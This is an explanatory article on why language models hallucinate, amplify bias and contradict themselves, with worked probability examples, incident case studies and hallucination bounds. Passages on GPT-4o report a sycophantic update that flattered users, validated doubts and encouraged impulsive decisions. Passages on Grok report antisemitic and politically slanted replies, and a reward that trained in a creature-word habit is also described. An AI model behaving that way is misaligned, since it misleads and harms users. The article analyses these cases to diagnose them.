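# Why language models hallucinate, amplify bias and contradict themselves: errors that come from the learned distribution

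## How a language model learns and produces its answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is given the words so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, with the user's question as the beginning of a text and the answer as its continuation. The probabilities come from training, during which another program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts a very large body of writing well.

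Language models commonly make three kinds of error. In hallucination, a model confidently states a plausible falsehood, such as a wrong birthday for a little-known person. In bias amplification, the model's output is more skewed than the text it learned from. For example, if 70% of the professors in that text are men, 90% of the professors in the model's stories might be men. In inconsistency, the answer changes with the wording of the question, so "When was she born?" and "What is her birthday?" can get different dates. Researchers usually attribute all three errors to the model's probabilities rather than to faulty code or badly written instructions. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how a model learns these probabilities and uses them to produce an answer.

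### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

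For any text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, so a different text would give different ones.

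Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt (the text the model receives), y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of Joan Tremlett, an invented retired surveyor. Her name appears on a few web pages, but her date of birth, 30 November, does not appear in the training text at all. The model answers with a month and then a day, and its probabilities might look like this (the numbers are made up, and they leave out the possibility of "I don't know"):

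| Answer | Probability of the month | Probability of the day, given the month | Probability of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.0140 |
| March 12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.0060 |
| May 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0036 |
| November 30 (correct) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| All other dates together | | | 0.9752 |

No date is much more probable than the others, and the model has about a 1 in 830 chance of producing the correct one. But whichever date it produces will read exactly like one for which the training text gave ample evidence.

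In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Pretraining

The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made up of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and passes the result on. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces gibberish.

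In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the network over an enormous collection of text and checks how much probability the network gave to the actual next token at each position. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise that probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next. Zeng and colleagues report that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, most of them from the internet.

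Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If "So long and thanks for" continues with "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1. The training program averages the loss over all positions.

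A small calculation shows what this average rewards. Jurafsky and Martin mention the sentence opening "The professor said that" as one from which a model may learn to associate professors with male pronouns. Suppose this opening occurs ten times in the training text, seven times with "he" next and three times with "she". If the model gives "he" the probability q and "she" the rest, the average loss is

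L(q) = −(0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q))

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. The loss therefore pushes the model to reproduce the proportions in the text. A model that gave "he" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss at the first "she". The formula does not account for whether a sentence is true or fair. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about hallucination, writing that this kind of training has no way to ensure that the generated text is correct.

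The proportions in the example are an empirical next-token distribution, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines as the frequency with which each token follows a given text in the training data. If the loss could reach its minimum, the model would exactly match the distribution the text came from. But most prompts never occurred word for word in the training data, so there are no counts to match, and the network's output depends on similar texts instead.

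Language models are useful because they can generalize from their training text. After training on many questions about who wrote which book, a network can give a good answer to an authorship question that did not appear in its training text in that form. Generalization also leads a model to make up a birthday for Joan Tremlett. The training text contains plenty of evidence that the answer to a birthday question is a month and a day, but none about which date is hers.

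This fitting produces the learned distribution, which is the set of probabilities that the trained model assigns to every possible continuation of a given text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

### Calibration

A distribution can be wrong about a single case and still express uncertainty accurately. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the usual example of a weather forecaster, taken from the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announced a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

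A language model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that answers with a probability of 0.3 are right about 30% of the time. A calibrated prediction isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on one day in four, a forecaster who announces a 25% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Similarly, suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of a thousand people who aren't mentioned in its training text, and it gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability for every person. Each date will be right about once in 365 cases, as the probabilities imply. The model is therefore calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong almost every time.

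Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for this in a 2025 paper. If a model puts too much total probability on the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training has not finished. Once no such rescaling lowers the loss, the total probability the model gives those texts matches how often they occur. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, at one probability threshold rather than at every level, but this is enough for the lower bound on hallucination that the paper proves. The available measurements are limited but agree with the argument. The paper reprints OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

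### Post-training and the system prompt

A base model continues text, which does not always answer the user's request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since one exercise in a list often follows another, but it does not explain the moon landing.

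Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of requests with suitable responses. The model still predicts the next token, but training scores only its predictions of the response tokens. Next, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Finally, developers train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and reward correct responses.

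Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate list of rules or facts. It moves probability from some continuations to others, and a response that becomes more probable may still be false. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in one published set of preferences, the chosen answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie is false. Such data still seem to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. In Joan Tremlett's case, post-training could move most of the probability to "I don't know", which is called abstention, or it could leave the probabilities of the different dates largely unchanged.

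Operators can also influence a model without training it, by writing a system prompt. This is text placed before the user's message, for example "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Answer concisely and correctly." Users normally do not see it. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude is thousands of tokens long. A system prompt adds to x, the text on which the probabilities depend, and leaves the weights unchanged. An instruction to be correct can therefore make some continuations more probable than others, but it cannot supply a birthday that is not stored in the weights.

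### Decoding and temperature

According to *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), training yields only probabilities, so producing a text from them also requires choosing a decoding rule.

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. With the probabilities in the table, it picks "January", then "1", and gives the same wrong birthday every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so it would give Joan Tremlett a different birthday on most attempts. Jurafsky and Martin explain that neither rule, unmodified, works well for ordinary writing. Greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text. Pure sampling picks an odd token fairly often because, although each one is improbable, there are so many of them.

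Temperature is a setting that lies between the two. Before there are any probabilities, the network produces a raw score for each token, written uᵢ for token i. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature τ divides every score first:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the results add up to 1. At τ = 1, the learned probabilities do not change. At τ = 0.5, every score doubles, which has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling. In the textbook's example, "all" then rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95. As τ approaches 0, the rule becomes greedy decoding, which is what a temperature of 0 means in practice. A high value such as 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

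In the birthday example, a temperature of 0.5 raises January from 14% to about 22% and lowers November, the correct month, from 6% to about 4%. The answers become more consistent but not more accurate. The same sharpening applies to "he" and "she", so the generated text can be more skewed than the learned distribution.

### The code and the weights

Most of this takes little code. To answer a question, a program joins the system prompt and the user's message and converts them to tokens. It then repeatedly runs the network, picks a token and appends it, until the model produces a special token that ends the response. The programmer Andrej Karpathy fitted both the training and the running of a small model into about 200 lines of Python. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) reproduces the comment at the top of his file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." *LLMs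 as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows that nanoGPT, a somewhat larger teaching program, computes the pretraining loss in a single line. A compact program for running a full-size model needs a few thousand lines, which are the same for every question.

The weights are far larger than the code. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion trainable numbers. DeepSeek says its V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion of them to produce each token. The same code would give different answers with different weights. No line of the code mentions Joan Tremlett or the pronouns of professors, and a programmer who steps through it to find out why the answer was 1 January will see only multiplications, additions and a choice among probabilities. The training program set all the weights together to lower the average prediction error over trillions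 of tokens, and there is in general no single weight that holds a birthday and that an engineer could correct.

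## Telling a faulty instruction from a learned tendency

A program that looks up birthdays in a table can also get Joan Tremlett's birthday wrong, for example if a clerk typed "3 November" into her row instead of "30 November". The program will return 3 November every time. A programmer can find the row by searching for her name and add the missing zero without changing anyone else's entry. A language model that answers 1 January has no such row to correct, and its code ran as written.

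A faulty instruction, such as the clerk's typing error, is an identifiable line of code, configuration or prompt whose correction alone removes the error. A distributional error, such as the model's guess, is a wrong output to which the learned distribution gives substantial probability even though the code and prompts work as written. The usual explanation of hallucination, bias amplification and inconsistency is that most cases are distributional errors. Finding a line whose correction removes a particular error would refute that explanation for that error.

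"A wrong output" has to cover all the wrong answers to a question taken together. In the made-up table of probabilities for Joan Tremlett, no single wrong date had a probability above 0.014, but the wrong dates together had 0.9988. "Correction" means changing or deleting a line that is already in the prompt. If an operator added Joan Tremlett's birthday to the system prompt, the model would probably get it right, but it would still invent birthdays for everyone else whose date is missing from its training text. The success of such a patch does not show that any existing line was wrong.

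### Three meanings of "instruction"

People use the word "instruction" for program code, prompts and training objectives, which work differently. A computer executes a line of code exactly, but a line in a prompt only shifts the model's probabilities, so the model may still give an answer that violates it. A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as the cross-entropy loss or a reward for responses that users like. It shapes the model's weights only during training, so correcting a faulty objective changes nothing until the developer trains the model again.

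The definition of a faulty instruction therefore includes code and prompts but not training objectives. An engineer who corrects a line of code or a prompt can see the result on the next request, but correcting an objective requires training a new model, and any of its answers may differ from the old ones.

### Expectations from ordinary software

People learn what to expect of bugs from ordinary software. A bug comes from a mistake in the code, which someone who reads carefully enough will find, and which stays fixed once a programmer has fixed it. The same input always gives the same output, and a team that agrees on a specification can write a program that meets it. Someone who expects the same of a chatbot will wonder why the engineers don't just find the faulty line, and will assume that chatbots become reliable as engineers fix the bugs.

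Learned behaviour doesn't meet most of these expectations. It comes from the combined effect of many training texts, and nobody has read them all. FineWeb, a widely used collection, has about 15 trillion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 85,000 years to finish it. Developers who find a mistake in a model's reasoning usually can't identify the texts responsible, so they train the model on more or better data. The retrained model may avoid the mistake on every prompt they test but repeat it on another. Even adding a question mark to a prompt can change the answer. Developers also can't take a requirement such as "never help with a crime" and work out weights that are certain to meet it.

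This contrast describes learned tendencies well, but it doesn't cover every chatbot failure. A chatbot is a model surrounded by a lot of ordinary software, and that software has caused some of the worst failures.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus…* (2025) reports that it did this in conversations about baseball, video games and the HBO brand. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a dog show photo and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

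xAI confirmed that the cause was an instruction. In the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change. By the next day the replies appeared to have stopped spreading. "Hard-coded" was only roughly right, since a program that prints a stored sentence would have used the same words each time, while Grok's replies made the same points in varying words. A line in a prompt would have this effect. As VentureBeat pointed out, xAI did not disclose exactly what had changed, so outsiders have to take the company's word for the details. Grok also posted a reply blaming a "rogue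 employee", but this adds no independent evidence, because the model generated it in the same way as its other replies.

The July incident was more complicated. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, added discarded instructions to its prompt. Grok posted antisemitic comments during the 16 hours the update was live. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that the company singled out. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI deleted the added instructions and retested the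 bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts. It said the incident did not affect other services that use Grok models.

These are the right tests, although the statement gives no figures for them. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, offered the competing explanation that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed. She also pointed to a different instruction, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, that xAI had added to the published prompt a few days earlier.

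Both explanations can be true. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. They were instructions to be blunt and to match the surroundings, so the hateful content had to come from the users' posts and from what the weights made probable after such posts. A model with different weights might only have become rude. If deleting the lines was enough to stop the replies, as xAI reports, the lines were still a faulty instruction, but they worked by bringing out something the model had learned.

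Other evidence from the same month shows how far prompts can move a model. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok a set of questions. By 11 July, xAI's updates, most of them simple changes to the prompt, had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

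Grok 4, then a new model, often searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its published system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*), but no line asked it to look for Musk's views. xAI attributed the habit to the model's own reasoning that, as an AI, it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI and so should look up what the company or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. The new line was meant to counter a learned tendency, but someone who saw only the fix might have thought it corrected a faulty instruction.

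### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time, none of them in the weights:

- A routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
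- A misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, sometimes made the decoding step drop the most probable token.

The misplaced Thai characters help make the definition of a distributional error more precise. The running system gave those characters a high probability, but the weights did not. The learned distribution is what the weights produce when the arithmetic is right, and these servers got the arithmetic wrong. Anthropic rolled back the change and the characters disappeared. Neither the misconfiguration nor the compiler bug affected Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

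The compiler bug shows that ordinary code can also fail unpredictably, and that its bugs can return after a fix. The bug's effects depended on which operations ran before it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. Unpredictable failures and returning bugs are therefore weak evidence that the fault lies in a model's weights.

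Anthropic's usual tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Similar problems appeared in spring 2026 in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line had passed weeks of internal testing. The company took it out after engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop with the line included.

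### Faults in the training signal

The sycophancy caused by an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o falls between a faulty instruction and an ordinary learned tendency. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025 and which OpenAI later withdrew, made ChatGPT too eager to please. As well as flattering people, ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

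OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The update added a post-training reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers because users sometimes prefer them. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

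People had made an identifiable decision that went wrong, as the clerk did with the birthday table, but the running software contained no faulty line of code. Deleting the thumbs-up reward on 26 April would have left ChatGPT just as sycophantic, because the tendency was already in the weights. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem within hours, then replaced the weights with those of the earlier version, which took about a day. The incident also supports the view that developers can't simply build a model to a specification. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but the update still did well in most tests before launch.

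It is easy to mistake a training fault for a prompt fault, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. It investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much of this came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, for which the system prompt asked for playful language. The prompt seemed to be the cause, because that setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everything else.

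However, a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt. OpenAI found that the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the habit too, so the company added a line to its programming tool's prompt to suppress it. The investigation shows that developers can sometimes trace a learned behaviour to a particular reward instead of guessing where it came from, although this habit was unusually easy to count.

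### Four tests

The probability of each answer to a user's question depends on the code, the surrounding prompt and the weights. Engineers can find which of these caused an error by changing one at a time and keeping the others fixed. The incidents suggest four tests.

| Test | Result that points to code or a prompt | Result that points to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revert the latest change | The error stops when the old code, settings or prompt return | The error stops only when the old weights return |
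| Remove the prompt, whole or line by line | The error stops | The error continues |
| Swap the model, keeping code and prompt | Very different models make the same error | The error stops |
| Resample, by repeating the question and by asking others | The same content appears whatever the question | Wrong answers to one question vary, or one wrong answer recurs on one topic only |

Reverting a change is most informative when nothing else has changed. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o undid several changes at once, so it showed that the update caused the problem but not which part of the update did. An error that remains after a revert may be a learned tendency, but it may also come from an older bug.

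Removing the whole prompt can mislead in the same way as the goblin example. If the error stops, the prompt helped produce it, but the prompt may only have brought out a tendency that training created. Removing one line at a time is more informative, though it can miss lines that do harm only in combination. Adding a line can't replace this test, because a new line can suppress a behaviour that no existing line caused.

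Swapping the model is a weaker test than it seems, because different companies train on much the same web text, and their models can share a misconception without sharing any code or prompt. Keeping the weights and changing the software around them is a better test. Anthropic already had this comparison, because two of its three bugs did not affect the same models on other companies' platforms.

Resampling is the only one of the four that an ordinary user can carry out, and Golbeck's reasoning about Grok was an informal version of it. But its results can be misleading. At temperature 0, a model that hasn't learned Joan Tremlett's birthday will give the same wrong date every time, which looks like a typing error in a table. The compiler bug was a fault in the code, but its effects came and went like random guesses.

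For Joan Tremlett, the tests all indicate a learned tendency. No recent change explains the wrong date. Without the system prompt, the model still lacks the correct date, and a different model trained on similar text would also have to guess. Resampling at an ordinary temperature gives different dates, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different wrong birthdays in three attempts.

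### An attempt to divide the blame

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to measure how much hallucination comes from prompts and how much from models. They gave five openly available models questions and summarizing tasks from standard test collections, using 100 examples per model from each collection. They presented each task in five versions: as a plain question, with worked examples, with a clear instruction, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and as a vague or misleading prompt.

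Their first measure, prompt sensitivity, shows how much a model's hallucination rate varies with the type of prompt:

PS = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Hᵢ − H̄|

Here Hᵢ is the model's hallucination rate with prompt type i, H̄ is its average rate and n is the number of prompt types. A model with rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% has an average of 30% and a prompt sensitivity of 0.06. The second measure, model variability, applies the same formula across models while keeping the prompt fixed. The border between "low" and "high" is the median of each measure, which was 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. Hallucination is "prompt-dominant" if prompt sensitivity is high and model variability is low, and "model-dominant" if the reverse is true. It is "mixed" if both are high and "unclassified" if both are low, which the paper interprets as noise.

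| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published label | Label by the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed | Unclassified |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed | Mixed |
| Gwen (the paper's spelling) | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed | On both borders |

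The labels are unreliable. Mistral's is wrong by the paper's own rule, and Gwen sits on both borders because it is the median model on both measures. Median borders also make the labels relative, so if every score fell to a tenth, all the labels would stay the same. The formula defines model variability for a prompt across a whole group of models, so it is unclear what a separate score for each model means.

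A deeper problem is that both measures record variation, and an error that comes from the learned distribution may not vary. Suppose all five models invent a birthday for Joan Tremlett whatever the prompt. The hallucination rate is then 100% for every model and prompt, so both scores are zero and the case counts as noise, even though it is a clear example of a learned tendency.

The survey's more basic finding is that hallucination rates varied with wording, averaging 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with step-by-step prompts. Even this gap is hard to interpret. The survey's sample step-by-step prompt, about the capital of Switzerland, already contains the answer "Bern", while its sample misleading prompt suggests Geneva. If the other prompts were similar, part of the difference comes from true or false information in the prompt. A caption elsewhere in the paper describes the effect of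 prompt type as weak. Anh-Hoang and colleagues also report hallucination rates for GPT-4 but say in their limitations that they did not evaluate it.

A hallucination can depend on the prompt without being caused by a faulty instruction. "Tell me about the Swiss capital" is vague but contains nothing false. If a model responds with an invented fact, the invention comes from the learned distribution, and a more specific question merely leads to a part of that distribution where true answers are more probable. The replies from the July version of Grok apparently required both the added instructions and a model with certain tendencies, so there may be no fact about what percentage of them was due to each.

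### Does every error trace back to code?

The distinction between a faulty instruction and a learned tendency holds even though people wrote the programs that collected the training text, computed the loss, adjusted the weights and picked the tokens of the answer. Code that contains no mistake can still produce a wrong output. A program that correctly averages a column of figures will give a misleading result if the figures come from an unrepresentative survey, and no change to the line that computes the average will correct it.

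The line of code that picks a token is a poor explanation for the error about Joan Tremlett's birthday, since any other rule for choosing among the dates would also be a guess. The line that computes the training loss is a better candidate, but changing it leaves the existing model as it is. A model trained with a different loss would have different probabilities for every prompt, including those the old model answered correctly, so the developers would have to test it to find out what had changed. It still could not reliably give a date that appears nowhere in its training text. At best it would answer "I don't know" more often. Scoring rules that reward guessing are one reason current models don't do this more.

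The objection is stronger if it concerns responsibility. OpenAI chose to reward its model for thumbs-up ratings, and it launched the sycophantic update even though some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Calling an error distributional helps engineers decide where to look for a repair, but it doesn't excuse the people who chose the training data and the rewards, or who decided the model was ready.

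## Why a well-trained model invents rare facts

The four tests trace Joan Tremlett's wrong birthday to the model's weights, but they don't show why training produced weights that invent dates. Errors in the training text or a training run that stopped too early could be the cause, but according to one line of theoretical work, even a model that has fitted error-free text well will invent facts of a certain kind. A simple count over the training text gives a rough estimate of how often this will happen.

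In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish predicting text from writing true text. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts such sentences well, but a model that writes them from its own probabilities will mostly write false ones, because almost any random combination of person, food, place and day is false.

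What someone ate for lunch and when they were born are arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn from other examples. Kalai and Vempala's argument covers only arbitrary facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic ones wrong.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

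Suppose a text mentions Albert Einstein's birthday four times, Marie Curie's three times, and three other people's once each. We can estimate the chance that the next birthday mentioned by the same source will be someone new's by checking whether the person in each of the ten mentions also appears in the other nine. Three of the ten mentions are of people who don't appear in the others, so the estimate is 3 in 10.

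This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that a new example will be one that the sample does not contain. For facts in a training text, the estimate is the singleton rate:

sr = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N

Here N is the number of training examples. The estimate is accurate for large samples. With a million examples, it is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time, according to a formula used in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper.

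Kalai and Vempala argue that even a text as large as the web can contain many singletons, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. For example, the notes of a town meeting may record facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, which can leave only one copy of a fact.

A model can memorize the facts in its training text, including the singletons. If it is calibrated, however, it also gives statements outside that text about as much probability as they have in real writing. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The model's errors therefore concern facts missing from the training text, and the singletons indicate how many of those there are.

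Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound that holds for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√N

The last two terms are small when the training text is large and the facts have many false alternatives. The bound applies to a model that writes without a prompt and cannot abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2025 and 2026 with a more general argument.

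### From writing answers to recognizing them

The general argument compares writing a valid answer with recognizing one. Kalai and colleagues define a classification problem called "Is it valid?", in which a classifier must label each text as valid or as an error. Half of the test examples are valid texts drawn from the same distribution as the training text. The other half are errors, drawn with equal probability from all the plausible errors.

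Any language model can serve as the classifier. Take the probability that the model gives to a text, and label the text valid if this probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This threshold is the probability that each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The theorem then states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, err_iiv is the share of test examples it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid answers. The calibration term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text those texts make up.

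Joan Tremlett's birthday shows how the terms behave. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know". Suppose that people who write about her always give the correct date, although the training text happened to include none of their writing. Four possible models would do as follows:

| Model's behaviour | 2 × err_iiv | \|V\|/\|E\| | δ | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
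|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always gives the correct date | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Always answers 1 January | 1.003 | 0.005 | 1 | None | 1 |

The bound is below zero in the last three rows, so it allows any error rate. The model that guesses evenly is calibrated, and the bound is close to its actual error. The model that abstains avoids error only by being as badly calibrated as possible, because it gives all its probability to a reply that people never write. The model that always answers 1 January is equally miscalibrated and always wrong. Poor calibration therefore lets a model without the fact avoid errors, but does not guarantee it.

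### Why the bound holds

The proof deals separately with answers above and below the threshold. Above it, the classifier labels every answer valid, so its mistakes are the answers that are actually errors. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives each one a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore produces these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

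Below the threshold, the classifier rejects everything, so its mistakes are valid texts. Valid texts make up half of the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of real text that lies below the threshold. The total probability the model assigns below the threshold differs from that share by at most δ. Valid texts can account for only a little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must belong to errors. Adding the error probabilities above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

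When the model answers prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones, so the term |V|/|E| stays small. The term is large for yes-or-no questions, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

### Why training keeps the calibration term small

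The bound would tell us little if trained models had a large δ. Cross-entropy training works against this, by the rescaling argument described earlier, and the algebra is short. Let a be the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold, and b the share of real text that they make up. Multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

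ln(s × a + 1 − a) − b × ln s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is a − b, which has absolute value δ. Suppose the model gives these texts a total probability of 0.6, but they make up only half of real text. The slope is then 0.1, so reducing s slightly lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 2/3, which brings the texts' total probability down to 0.5.

The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. There is less direct evidence. Kalai and Vempala point out that OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 concern answers to a multiple-choice test, not calibration over the facts that a model generates. According to Kalai and colleagues, an auditor could estimate δ by sampling training texts and the model's own texts and comparing how many of each are above the threshold.

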